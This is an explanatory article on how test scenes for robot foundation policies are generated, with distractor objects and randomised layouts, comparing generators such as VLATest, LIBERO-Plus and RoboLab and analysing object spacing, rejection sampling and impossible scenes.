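# Robot foundation policies under distractor objects and randomised scene layouts: how test scenes are generated and what the failures show

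## Robot foundation policies and the scenes they are tested in

In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the mug". Developers used to train a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. A foundation policy learns from many thousands of demonstrations, often on several kinds of robot, and developers then adapt the same network to many jobs.

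Most tests of these policies involve manipulation, such as picking up, moving, stacking or placing objects. A test begins with a scene, usually a table with objects on it, in a simulator or a laboratory. The robot then makes one attempt at the task, called a rollout, which ends when it succeeds or reaches a time limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. The best policies succeed nearly every time on some well-known test sets, but they often fail when the table also holds a few objects unrelated to the task, or when the usual objects start in different positions.

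### From camera image to movement

The most common kind of robot foundation policy is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's team took a vision-language model, a network trained on web text and images to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and trained it further to output robot commands. The team hoped that knowledge from the web would carry over to physical control, and to some extent it did. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a robot that moved a Coke can towards a photograph of Taylor Swift, although the robot data contained nothing about her.

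Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the control loop in *VLATest*. The model converts the instruction and the current camera image into tokens, the units that the network processes. From these it predicts action tokens, which a final layer turns into seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves along each axis, three for how it rotates, and one for how far it opens or closes. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of steps. Moving the Coke can might take dozens of rounds.

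Most recent manipulation models predict several movements at once. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, the policy is

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁].

Here Iₜ stands for the images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction and qₜ for the state of the robot's body, such as its joint positions. The output Aₜ is an "action chunk" of H future movements. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors and let a slow network control a robot that needs frequent commands. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, runs at about six steps a second. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second.

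Models also differ in how they produce the numbers. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into bins and picks a bin much as a language model picks a word. π0 and its successor π0.5 use flow matching. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in full. During training, a recorded chunk a is mixed with random noise ε to get tε + (1 − t)a, where t = 1 is pure noise, and the network learns the direction ε − a from the chunk to the noise. When the robot runs, the model starts from noise and works back along that direction to a smooth chunk. Because the noise is random, the robot can succeed on one rollout and fail on the next from the same starting scene.

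Most vision-language-action (VLA) models receive only the current observation, so an object that becomes hidden behind another on a crowded table is missing from their input.

A smaller family, the world-action models, starts from a video-generating network and predicts the coming camera images together with the actions. One of these, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and runs at about seven steps a second. After each chunk, it replaces its predicted images with the real ones so that prediction errors do not accumulate.

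### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Robot foundation policies learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and commands, and the network learns to reproduce the commands from the images. According to Lee, Google's workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 such episodes over 17 months, in three purpose-built test kitchens, to collect the data behind RT-2.

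Pretraining is the first stage and uses the broadest data. OpenVLA was pretrained on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot. π0 was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot configurations. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of demonstrations from the robot or tasks at hand. This fits the network to a particular arm and particular camera positions, but it can also fit the network to incidental details of the demonstrations, such as where the mug usually stood. A revised fine-tuning method raised OpenVLA's average score on one standard benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%.

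In a zero-shot test, the policy gets no further training on the test task or environment. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies zero-shot on household manipulation. The rooms and tasks were new to the policies, but all five had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations from the same type of robot arm.

A policy's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what task-specific training it had, because even a little can raise the rate sharply. GR00T 2, a world-action model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, succeeded zero-shot in 40% of attempts across 50 tasks new to the robot, and in 95% after five demonstrations of each task, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

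### The test environments

Four simulated environments and one collection of real recordings recur in this field.

**LIBERO** is a set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm, a common research robot, in four suites that vary the spatial arrangement, the objects, the goals and the length of the task. It is the most widely reported VLA benchmark, and policies are normally trained on demonstrations from the simulator before testing. Scores are now near the maximum. Kadam and Parsa list several models between 97% and 99%, including some with no robot pretraining, so researchers can no longer use LIBERO to measure what large-scale pretraining adds.

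**ManiSkill** is a simulator in which researchers build their own manipulation scenes. Wang and colleagues used its second version to generate 18,604 test scenes. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) used ManiSkill to place up to five household objects in front of a simulated Franka arm, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist.

**SIMPLER**, also called SimplerEnv, simulates two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the small WidowX arm. Its developers matched the simulations to the real set-ups in appearance and control behaviour, and policies' results in simulation correlate strongly with their results on the real robots.

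**MolmoSpaces** is much larger, with more than 20,000 indoor scenes and more than 22,000 objects that a robot can handle. It supports tests of policies that have never trained in it.

**DROID** is a dataset of about 75,000 real-world demonstrations on a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. Its standard hardware has become a common reference, and Guru and colleagues reproduced the arm, gripper and camera settings in MolmoSpaces so that policies trained on DROID would control a similar robot there.

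### Where the tested policies stand in late 2026

Robot models become outdated quickly, and published failure rates are usually for models that anyone can download. Five models appear repeatedly in tests with changed scenes. The details below come from Kadam and Parsa and from Guru and colleagues.

| Policy | Released | Kind | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | VLA | Picks each action number from a fixed set of bins |
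| π0 | October 2024 | VLA | Generates smooth action chunks by flow matching |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | VLA | Cleaned homes that were absent from its training data |
| MolmoAct2 | 2026 | VLA | Produces an estimate of depth as a reasoning step |
| DreamZero | 2026 | World-action model | Predicts video together with actions |

OpenVLA and π0 are now used mainly for comparison. π0.5 is old by the field's standards, but Larchenko and colleagues report that it is still widely used as a base for fine-tuning, and they built their entry to a 2026 household-robot contest on it. They also describe MolmoAct2 as increasingly prominent. DreamZero and the newer GR00T 2 belong to the world-action family.

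Several companies have newer systems. Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π0.7 in April 2026, and offers its latest models for fine-tuning and use over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning on 9 November 2026 (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026) and planned to release the weights in December. In the same month, *ScaleVLA* (2026) scaled the VLA design to 552 billion parameters, while most recent models have three to seven billion. The five policies that Guru and colleagues tested included none of these systems, so their results describe good open models, not the best that existed by the end of the year.

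General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots without a specialised policy. Larchenko and colleagues let an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra take over 14 simulated household tasks, where it averaged 0.639 on a scale that gives partial credit, against 0.108 for their π0.5-based policy. They had picked those 14 tasks because the agent did better on them, so the comparison is biased in its favour. The model is also slow, with 易 reporting 18.56 seconds for a single GPT-6 Astra decision on another robot benchmark. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of the same model, describes such systems as unevenly reliable across tasks.

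### One policy, two very different scores

π0.5 averages 97.5% success on LIBERO, with no suite below 96%. Emukpere and colleagues take that figure from LeRobot, a community-maintained library of robot-learning code. They point out that the scenes vary little, with each object starting within a region 2 to 5 cm wide. Guru and colleagues gave π0.5 a task that sounds simpler, lifting one named object, in 1,000 cluttered MolmoSpaces scenes. It succeeded in 14.1% of them (±2.3 percentage points). The task was possible in every scene, since a planning program with full knowledge of each scene had completed it.

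The gap should not be attributed to clutter alone, because the two scores come from different networks with the same name. The first was trained on demonstrations from LIBERO itself. The second was trained on real DROID recordings, and its training did not include these simulated rooms. The tasks also differ, and MolmoSpaces varies the positions of the camera and the robot's base from scene to scene.

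A distractor is an object that the task does not involve, and the target is the object that the instruction names. In the MolmoSpaces test, success falls by more than half between scenes with no distractor near the target and scenes with five or more. As a rough calculation, halving 97.5% would still leave almost 49%, so much of the drop to 14.1% probably comes from the training and the surroundings. To measure the effect of the objects, an experimenter has to hold the policy, its training and the task fixed, and change only the objects.

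### Adding objects and moving them

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a test scene into seven kinds: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise. Its "layout" category combines two quite different changes, adding distractors (which the paper calls "confounding objects") and moving the target, though the paper also reports them separately. It is clearer to use "layout" only for the positions and orientations of objects, and to treat added objects as a separate kind of change.

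Adding a distractor and moving the target place different demands on a policy. If an experimenter adds a can beside the mug, the robot has to choose the right object, but the correct reach stays the same as long as the can is not in the way. If the experimenter moves the mug, the correct reach changes. A policy that has only learned to reach for the mug's usual place can therefore pass the test with the added can and fail when the mug is moved. Fei and colleagues saw this pattern in several models, including π0, with performance falling little when objects were added and much more when the target was moved. Distractors can still hurt performance, as dense clutter does in MolmoSpaces.

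Changing the lighting, camera or wording alters the image or the instruction but leaves every object in place, so the correct movement stays the same. A failure under a new camera angle therefore has a different cause from a failure to find a mug that has moved, even if the gripper ends up empty in both cases. Changes that leave the objects in place can reduce success more than adding distractors or moving objects. In tests by Fei and colleagues, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera viewpoint changed, but only to 70.4% when the object layout changed.

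Few experiments fully separate adding distractors from moving objects. The generator of Wang and colleagues places the target objects at new random positions in every scene before it adds any distractors, so its cluttered scenes also have unfamiliar layouts. Guru and colleagues create clutter by gathering objects already in the room around the target, so adding distractors near the target also changes the room's layout. An added object can also hide the target from the camera or block the arm's path, which makes the target harder to reach as well as to identify.

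## How a random test scene is put together

VLATest, Wang and colleagues' scene generator, starts with a task and a list of objects and generates the rest of the scene. It can vary ten properties, which they call operators.

| Part of the scene | Operators |
|---|---|
| Target objects | type, position, orientation |
| Distractors | number, type, position, orientation |
| Light | intensity |
| Camera | position, orientation |

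They chose these ten factors because varying them does not change the task. A policy trained to pick up cans may meet an unfamiliar can in a new place under brighter light, but it still only has to pick up a can.

### The algorithm step by step

The generator takes seven inputs: an object database, a task, the number of targets, the number of distractors, a minimum distance between objects, and two switches for changing the light and the camera.

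1. It shuffles the database. From here on it takes objects off the list one at a time, so every draw is random and no object can appear twice in a scene.
2. It sets up an empty set of targets, an empty set of distractors, and the default light and camera.
3. It draws the targets. "Pick up A" needs one, while "move A near B", "put A on B" and "put A into B" need two. Each target gets a random position and orientation, away from any target already on the table. If A happened to land on B, the robot would have nothing left to do.
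4. It checks that the targets suit the task. An apple can sit on a plate but not on a ball, and it does not fit inside a Coke can. Wang and colleagues wrote a list of unsuitable objects by hand for the "put on" and "put into" tasks. If the check fails, the program draws new targets.
5. It draws the distractors from the objects that remain, and gives each a random position and orientation away from everything already placed.
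6. If the light switch is on, it multiplies the normal intensity by a random factor between 1/20 and 20.
7. If the camera switch is on, it moves the camera a short distance and turns it by a small angle, so that the whole scene stays in view.
8. It compares the scene with all earlier ones, to avoid duplicates.

Wang and colleagues generated no two identical scenes. Positions come from a continuous range, so an exact repeat is practically impossible, and two scenes that differ by a millimetre would count as different.

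The algorithm as printed has a slip in step 5. Write T for the set of targets, C for the set of distractors, and (o, p, r) for a new distractor with its position and orientation. The printed update is

C ← T ∪ {(o, p, r)},

which replaces the distractor set with the targets plus the newest distractor, so that all earlier distractors drop out. The intended step is

C ← C ∪ {(o, p, r)}.

This is evidently only a printing error, since the paper shows a finished scene with two distractors. The loop in steps 3 and 4 also lacks a line that resets T to the empty set after a failed check. As printed, a rejected apple and ball would stay in T while the program drew two more objects.

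Wang and colleagues tested light and camera changes only on the 1,434 cases in which a model had succeeded under normal conditions. They repeated each case three times with new light and three times with a new camera pose. These repeats make up 8,604 of their 18,604 scenes, and the other 10,000 are random layouts. Because the model had already succeeded in every repeated case, its score could only stay the same or fall.

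### One scene by hand

Suppose the task is "pick up", with one target and two distractors drawn from the 18-object database that Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments. The objects below come from a scene in their paper, but the coordinates are invented. Coordinates are in metres, and distances are measured from centre to centre.

After the shuffle, the Pepsi can is next on the list, so it becomes the target. A fixed template turns its name into the instruction. The "pick up" task has no list of unsuitable objects, so the can passes the check. The sampler places it at (0.10, 0.20), rotated by 40 degrees.

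The next object is a 7 Up can, the first distractor. The sampler draws (0.18, 0.26), which is only 0.10 m from the Pepsi can, and the experiments used a minimum of 0.15 m. A simple sampler would draw again. The second draw, (0.30, 0.20), is 0.20 m from the Pepsi can, so the sampler keeps it. A Red Bull can then goes at (0.20, 0.32), about 0.156 m from each of the other two cans. With the misprinted update, the distractor set would now contain the Pepsi can and the Red Bull can, but not the 7 Up can.

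The light and camera switches are off, so the scene is complete. The published scenes are stored as text files, so any number of policies can be tested with the same three cans in the same places.

In a scene with two distractors, the chance of drawing exactly these three cans in these roles is 1 in 2,448, because the Pepsi can is the target in 1 of 18 draws and the other 17 objects form 136 possible pairs of distractors. The main experiment had 1,000 "pick up" scenes with zero to three distractors. If each number of distractors was equally likely, about 250 scenes had two, and the combination had roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing at least once.

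### What the random draws build into the test

The more objects the database contains, the less often a fixed number of scenes tests each pair. For "move A near B", 18 objects give 306 ordered pairs, so 1,000 scenes cover each pair about three times on average. Wang and colleagues also generated scenes from a second database of 56 objects from YCB, a standard collection of scanned household items. These objects give 3,080 ordered pairs, at least two thirds of which never occur in 1,000 scenes. A larger database therefore supports a broader claim about objects in general but a weaker one about any particular object. The YCB scenes were meant to test objects missing from the policies' training data, so a comparison between the two databases changes both how familiar the objects are and how varied they are.

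Database size also affects how often the robot sees a lookalike. The generator treats a Coke can and a Pepsi can as different objects, so both can appear in one scene, but only by chance. Suppose the target is a can and the database contains six other cans. Two random distractors will include at least one of them in about 60% of scenes if the database has 18 objects, and in about 21% if it has 56. The instruction is equally easy to confuse in both cases, but the confusion would show up less often with the larger database. To study similarity, Wang and colleagues had to pick out two groups of lookalikes from the database by hand (soft-drink cans of different brands and cubes of different colours), then sort finished results by whether the target and distractors were alike.

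A more direct way would be to choose the lookalikes in advance. The commands Wang and colleagues published with their code let a user set the task, the number of scenes, the number of distractors and the database. None of these commands specifies a particular distractor or its position.

The paper describes the pose sampler only as random, which presumably means uniform, with every free spot on the table equally likely. If so, the success rate is an average over the area of the table, and a far corner counts as much as the spot right in front of the robot. In real kitchens, the mug is usually near the kettle. A uniform test is good for finding out whether a policy depends on that placement, but poor for predicting how often the policy would fail in a kitchen where the mug is nearly always near the kettle.

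### Scenes from a video or a phrase

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video of a real scene. It takes one frame and finds and cuts out the objects one at a time, filling in the picture behind each before looking for the next. It builds a 3D model of every object, and a vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction. A physics simulator then separates any overlapping objects. The result is a simulated copy of the real scene, which the system can vary.

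To change the layout, a user or a vision-language model picks one object as an anchor. The program then gives each other object one or more relations to the anchor: left of, right of, in front of, behind, on top of, or inside. A spoon that was to the right of a plate may end up to its left, or on it. The user decides which relations make sense for the task. These changes are coarser than VLATest's random coordinates, but a person would notice them and could describe them.

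SimFoundry adds distractors in a separate step, up to a limit the user sets. They come from the object library of BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household activities, and the user can filter them by mass, volume, density and category. The program places them so that they don't touch each other or the objects already there. A volume filter can exclude a stockpot that would leave the arm no room, so that a failure is more likely to come from not recognising the target. A category filter can fill the table with other cans, which happens in VLATest only by chance. Ranawaka and colleagues used the varied layouts to train and test policies.

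In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the user types only a theme, such as "messy counter". A large language model receives the theme and a catalogue listing the names and dimensions of about 300 objects. It selects objects and specifies their arrangement using four types of relation, called predicates: place x in y, place x on y, cluster several objects around x, and place x anywhere. If the model positions an object relative to one that does not exist, the program keeps the first object and places it anywhere.

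A solver turns the relations into coordinates. It places a plate before the apple that belongs on it, then tries up to 20 random positions for the apple until its bounding box doesn't overlap anything else on the plate. To place an object in a bowl, it divides the floor of the bowl into a grid and uses the first free cell. On the open table, it pushes overlapping objects apart. If the number of overlaps hasn't fallen for ten rounds, it shifts everything randomly and continues.

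Then the physics simulator lets the scene settle under gravity for 300 steps. If an object moves more than a set distance, typically 2 cm, the language model gets an error message (for example, that the apple fell off the plate) and revises its plan.

Yang and colleagues compared 100 of these scenes with scenes from a simpler program, in which a language model chose the objects and a grid set their positions. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, chose the RoboLab images 82% of the time. RoboLab's scenes also had more objects, about 27 on average against 14. GPT-4.1 was given only images, so the comparison measures how convincing the scenes look, not whether they expose a policy's mistakes. The paper's policy scores do not test the automatic generator either, because the 120 tasks in the RoboLab benchmark are handmade.

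A difference that matters more for distractors is that VLATest draws the target first and adds distractors around it, while a RoboLab scene has neither until someone writes an instruction for it. With "put the orange in the bowl", the apple beside the orange is a distractor, and changing the instruction to "put the apple in the bowl" swaps their roles without changing the starting image. An experimenter can use such a pair of instructions to test whether a policy follows the instruction or reaches for whatever it usually reaches for.

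### Editing an existing task

A third approach keeps a standard task and changes one thing about it. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20 tasks from RLBench, an older suite of simulated manipulation tasks. It defined 14 factors, which a user can switch on and adjust in a configuration file, alone or together. Distractors were a single factor, in the same "background" group as table colour and wall texture. The documentation defines this factor as spawning a random object in the robot's workspace. The program chose distractors from 78 YCB models and placed them within preset boundaries, on the table or on another object.

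Distractors are a single factor with a single score, so it is impossible to tell whether their number, their resemblance to the target or their position lowered it. Pumacay and colleagues did not treat moving the target as a factor, because RLBench varies object positions in every episode, including those with no other change. Their baseline is therefore harder in this respect than LIBERO's, where objects hardly move.

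They also wrote down an assumption that the other generators make without stating it. Let x be what the robot senses and y the action it should take. A changed scene alters the inputs but not the rule that links inputs to actions:

p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train), but p(y_test | x_test) = p(y_train | x_train).

Changing the scene but not the robot's task is an example of what statisticians call covariate shift. Because the task is the same, a failure in the changed scene counts against the policy.

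In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues apply the same idea to the 40 tasks in LIBERO. Each task has a description file, in BDDL format, that lists its objects, their placement and the goal. To add distractors, the program writes extra objects into this file, chosen from 416 that the original tasks do not use. The target stays where it was, unlike in VLATest.

To move the target, the program shifts its starting position along three axes and rotates it about three axes, as long as the instruction stays true. In "pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box", the bowl can move but has to remain next to the box, because the instruction uses the box to identify the bowl. This condition is sensible, but it makes the test milder because the bowl cannot move far and the cookie box still shows where it is.

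| Generator | Input | Output | Source of distractors | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE COLOSSEUM (2024) | An RLBench task | The same task with chosen factors changed | 78 YCB models | Which factors to change, and their ranges |
| VLATest (2025) | A task type and an object database | A new random scene | The same database as the targets (18 or 56 objects) | Number of distractors, spacing, light and camera switches |
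| LIBERO-Plus (2025) | A LIBERO task | An edited version of the task | 416 objects | Which kind of change to test |
| SimFoundry (2026) | A video | A simulated copy and variations on it | BEHAVIOR library, with filters | Allowed relations, filters, maximum number |
| RoboLab (2026) | A theme in words | A furnished scene, ready for an instruction | Anything in the scene that the instruction leaves out | The theme, and later the instruction |

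### How LIBERO-Plus grades difficulty

LIBERO-Plus also differs from the other four in that its scenes were chosen partly by how existing policies performed on them. Fei and colleagues generated 500 candidates for each of LIBERO's four suites under each of seven kinds of change, 14,000 in total, and ran several widely used models on them. They discarded the candidates that all or most of the models solved, balanced the categories, and kept 10,030, including 1,525 of the 2,000 layout candidates. LIBERO-Plus therefore leans towards scenes that were difficult for the models of 2025, so an average over it does not represent performance under random changes to LIBERO.

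They then sorted the remaining scenes into five levels by how many of four reference models solved each one. The models were OpenVLA-OFT (OpenVLA with the revised fine-tuning), π0, its variant π0-fast, and UniVLA. A scene is level 1 if all four solved it, level 2 if three did, level 3 if two did, level 4 if one did, and level 5 if none did.

Fei and colleagues set the levels using rollouts from the four reference models. On those rollouts, by definition, each model scores 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5, and their average is 75%, 50% and 25% at levels 2, 3 and 4. A graph of their success falling from level to level therefore shows only how the levels were defined. The same graph for a fifth model is evidence of whether the same scenes are hard for that model too.

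The four policies are also similar to one another. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are both built on the same vision-language model, Prismatic-7B, and π0-fast is π0 with a different way of encoding actions. If an arrangement makes one member of a pair fail, the other may well fail too, and the scene then moves up two levels because of one shared weakness.

A scene's level also depends on chance, since π0's output is partly random. If each of the four had an even chance of succeeding on a scene and made one attempt, the scene would land in level 3 with probability 3/8, in levels 2 and 4 with probability 1/4 each, and in levels 1 and 5 with probability 1/16 each. Repeated attempts would reduce this scatter.

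For layout changes, a higher level does not necessarily mean more distractors or a longer move. A level 2 scene might have five extra objects, while a level 4 scene has only one in an awkward place. Level 5 is the hardest to interpret. It contains scenes that a better policy could solve, but it may also contain some that are impossible for any policy because the target is out of reach or blocked.

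## Spacing the objects and discarding impossible scenes

If a robot fails in a scene where the task was impossible, the failure is not evidence against the policy. Scene generators reduce the number of such scenes by keeping objects a minimum distance apart and discarding finished scenes that fail certain checks. Both methods also remove some scenes that are possible but hard, which can make a policy look better than it is.

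### Reasons for a minimum distance

The minimum placement distance is the smallest gap that a generator allows between two objects. Its most basic purpose is to prevent overlap. A simulator will load two overlapping cans, but it pushes them apart once the physics starts, sometimes hard enough to throw one off the table. Cans that only touch may slide or tip over, leaving the robot with a different layout from the one the generator recorded.

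Without a minimum distance between objects, some tasks would also be complete before the robot moved. Wang and colleagues count "move A near B" as a success once A is within 5 cm of B, and a random layout could place them that close by chance. They prevent this by keeping objects at least 15 cm apart.

The gripper's fingers also have to fit on either side of the target, and a tall box right beside a short can may leave no room for them. In *Distracted Robot*, a study of cluttered scenes, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) therefore kept a gap between all objects and a separate clearance around the target.

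A distractor that is far enough away should also leave the robot's movement unchanged. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build a test that needs no definition of success. They run a policy on a scene, add objects far from the target, run it again and compare the gripper's two paths. If the paths differ by more than a set tolerance, the policy fails. Distance from the target is not quite enough, because an object 30 cm from a target mug can still stand between the mug and the gripper. Valle and colleagues mention that the added object should not cross the planned path, but their formal rule only requires it to be far from the target.

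### Rejection sampling

Most generators enforce the distance by trial and error, a method called rejection sampling. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.randomization.samplers* contains a short example. Each object has a radius, and the program places the objects one after another:

1. It draws a random position within the allowed area.
2. It measures the distance from there to the centre of every object already on the table.
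3. It accepts the position if each distance is greater than the sum of the two objects' radii.
4. Otherwise it draws again, up to a maximum number of trials.

If every trial fails, the function returns a position of zero instead of stopping with an error. That position may be on top of another object, and the function prints a warning only if the user has switched messages on. A user who asks for too many objects for the table can therefore get overlapping objects without noticing.

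A radius describes an object's shape only roughly. The simulator robosuite uses radii too, and its *How to create a custom object* defines the radius by a horizontal circle that the object stays within. The circle fits a can closely, but a spoon 20 cm long needs a circle 20 cm across, so two spoons can never lie side by side, although they often do in a real kitchen. Some generators, including RoboLab, use bounding boxes instead, as does the solver described in *Object Placement*, a guide to NVIDIA's simulation software Isaac Sim.

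A single fixed distance is even cruder. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they measure their 15 cm between the objects' centres or their edges. For two drinks cans 6.6 cm wide, 15 cm between centres leaves a gap of 8.4 cm, while 15 cm between edges puts the centres 21.6 cm apart. With large objects, a fixed distance between centres may not prevent overlap. A can whose centre is 15 cm from the centre of a 26 cm plate would stand partly on the rim.

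A collision check may also cover only some of the objects in a scene. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *Scatter_2d is not guaranting collision free scatter*, a user reported collisions in a scene of randomly scattered pallets, although the collision check was on. A respondent explained that the check compared the scattered objects with one another but not with their surroundings.

### How much room the spacing takes up

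Suppose that k objects are already on a table of area A, and that the generator requires a distance d between centres. Each object rules out a circle of radius d for the centre of the next one. Together the circles cover at most kπd², so a new random position is acceptable with probability

P(accept) ≥ 1 − kπd²/A.

The table below applies this bound to a 35 × 50 cm workspace. That size comes from Emukpere and colleagues, who placed five objects on it with a rejection sampler that only prevented collisions. The 15 cm column therefore combines two studies and illustrates the geometry, not the actual VLATest scenes.

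| Object to place | d = 5 cm | d = 10 cm | d = 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 0.87 | 0.46 | no information |
| Fifth | 0.82 | 0.28 | no information |

At 15 cm spacing, each circle has an area equal to 40% of the table's. The lower bound on the chance that a draw is valid is 0.19 for the third object, so the program needs at most about five draws on average. For the fourth object, the three circles have a combined area larger than the table's, so the bound falls below zero.

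The true probability is higher than the bound, because the circles overlap and extend past the table's edge. For the second object, this probability averages 0.71 over all positions of the first. Twelve objects fit at this spacing in a three-by-four grid, but a program that never moves an object after placing it can get stuck much earlier. For example, six objects in an evenly spaced two-by-three grid, with gaps of 17.5 cm one way and 16.7 cm the other, leave no acceptable position for a seventh.

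### Redrawing one object or the whole layout

When a new object lands too close to another, the program can redraw only that object, or it can discard the whole layout and start again. Both methods produce only valid layouts, but the probability of getting a particular layout depends on the method.

Take a target and one distractor, with 15 cm between centres on the same table. If the target is in the middle, it rules out a full circle and leaves 60% of the table for the distractor. In a corner it rules out only a quarter of a circle and leaves 90%. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two positions and F(x₁) for the area that the target leaves free. If the program redraws only the distractor, the probability density of a layout is

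p(x₁, x₂) = (1/A) · (1/F(x₁)).

Each position in a smaller free area has a higher probability density, so any particular layout with the target in the middle is about 1.5 times as likely as one with the target in a corner. If the program redraws both objects after every failure, all valid layouts are equally likely, because each complete draw is uniform and discarding the invalid ones does not change the relative chances of the rest.

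Giving every valid layout the same probability makes the effect of distractors harder to measure. More of the valid layouts have the target near an edge, so the target now lands in a corner spot about 1.5 times as often as in a middle spot. This shift towards the edges grows as distractors are added, so part of any fall in the success rate may come from targets that are harder to reach. Placing the target first and redrawing only the distractors avoids the shift, because the target's position stays uniform however many distractors follow. VLATest appears to work this way. In tasks with two targets, only the first has a uniform position.

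Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer either method. With a minimum spacing of 15 cm, only a few percent of random five-object layouts are valid, so redrawing the whole layout takes dozens of attempts, but each attempt requires checking only ten distances.

### Keeping the crowded scenes

The larger drawback of a long minimum distance is that it removes crowded scenes, where policies do worst. Real tables are often more crowded than a 15 cm minimum allows. Guru and colleagues had an AI model examine 396 random recordings from DROID, and in 86% of them it found at least one object within 1.5 target-widths of the target in the image. For a drinks can seen from directly above, 1.5 target-widths would be about 10 cm.

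The generator for the MolmoSpaces-CommonSense benchmark sets a maximum distance from the target instead of a minimum distance between objects. It filters the graspable objects in the room and moves the remaining ones to within a given radius of the target. The simulator checks that nothing is touching at the moment of placement, before the objects fall and settle.

The generator describes each new position in spherical coordinates around the target. With radius r, polar angle φ and compass direction θ,

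x = r sin φ cos θ, y = r sin φ sin θ, z = r cos φ.

The polar angle φ, measured down from the vertical, determines whether the clutter surrounds the target or covers it. With a radius of 12 cm and φ = 80°, an object starts 11.8 cm to the side of the target and 2.1 cm above its centre, so it usually comes to rest beside it. At φ = 20°, the object starts 4.1 cm to the side and 11.3 cm above, and probably lands on top. Guru and colleagues used high angles for their "occlusion" tasks and low angles for their "covering" tasks.

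The contact check applies only before the objects fall. Afterwards, a can may lean against the target, or a box may have rolled a bottle away from it. These scenes look more like a full kitchen counter than evenly spaced cans do, but the gripper may no longer have room. The angle does not fully determine where the objects land, so some meant to surround the target may end up partly on it.

Rasouli and colleagues kept random placement and corrected the shortage of crowded scenes afterwards through sampling. They added 1 to 12 objects to scenes from SIMPLER and computed a clutter score for each result, which measures how much colour, contrast and edge orientation vary across an image at several scales. The score combines the robot's own view with a view from above, because an object hidden from the robot's camera can still obstruct the arm. They then grouped the scenes by score and sampled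 evenly from the groups, for 6,000 scenes in total.

Sampling evenly across groups gives rare, crowded scenes as much weight as common ones, so the average success rate over these scenes is not the rate for random placement. Grouping also cannot recover scenes that the minimum gap between objects has already ruled out.

### Why impossible scenes distort a comparison

Let u be the share of impossible scenes in a test, and s the policy's success rate in the possible ones. The measured success rate is then

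(1 − u)s.

When two policies face the same scenes, u lowers both scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A comparison between few and many distractors is less reliable, because added objects can block the target and so raise u. Suppose a policy solves half of the scenes that can be solved, however many distractors there are. If no scene is impossible without distractors but 20% are impossible with four, its measured success falls from 50% to 40%, even though the distractors have not made it any worse at the solvable scenes.

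Discarding scenes can cause the opposite error. If a check removes difficult but possible scenes, and removes more of them as the table fills up, the measured effect of distractors will be smaller than the real one.

### Unsuitable pairs and ambiguous instructions

The simplest check uses only the objects' names, as in Wang and colleagues' hand-made list of unsuitable objects. Such a list misses any bad pair its makers did not think of, and a large database contains thousands of pairs. It also can't account for how or where an object is placed. A bowl is a suitable container for an apple, but not if it is upside down or beyond the arm's reach.

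The list can also exclude too much. Wang and colleagues reject placing an apple on a ball because balancing it would be very challenging, though not necessarily impossible. No planner has confirmed that the remaining tasks in VLATest scenes are possible. The seven policies they tested succeeded in only 0.5% of "put into" scenes on average, but without knowing how many of these scenes are solvable, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the policies.

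A scene is also unfair if it makes the instruction ambiguous. If the instruction is "pick up the Coke can" and there are two Coke cans, a robot can follow it correctly and still take the one the test counts as wrong. Rasouli and colleagues removed distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous. VLATest rules out exact duplicates but allows a Coke can beside a Pepsi can.

That is reasonable as long as the cans look different in the camera image. With random orientations, both labels may face away from the camera, and the image then does not show which can the instruction refers to, even though its wording is clear. A stricter rule that removed all similar objects would solve this, but it would also remove the lookalikes needed to test object recognition.

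### Visibility and room to grasp

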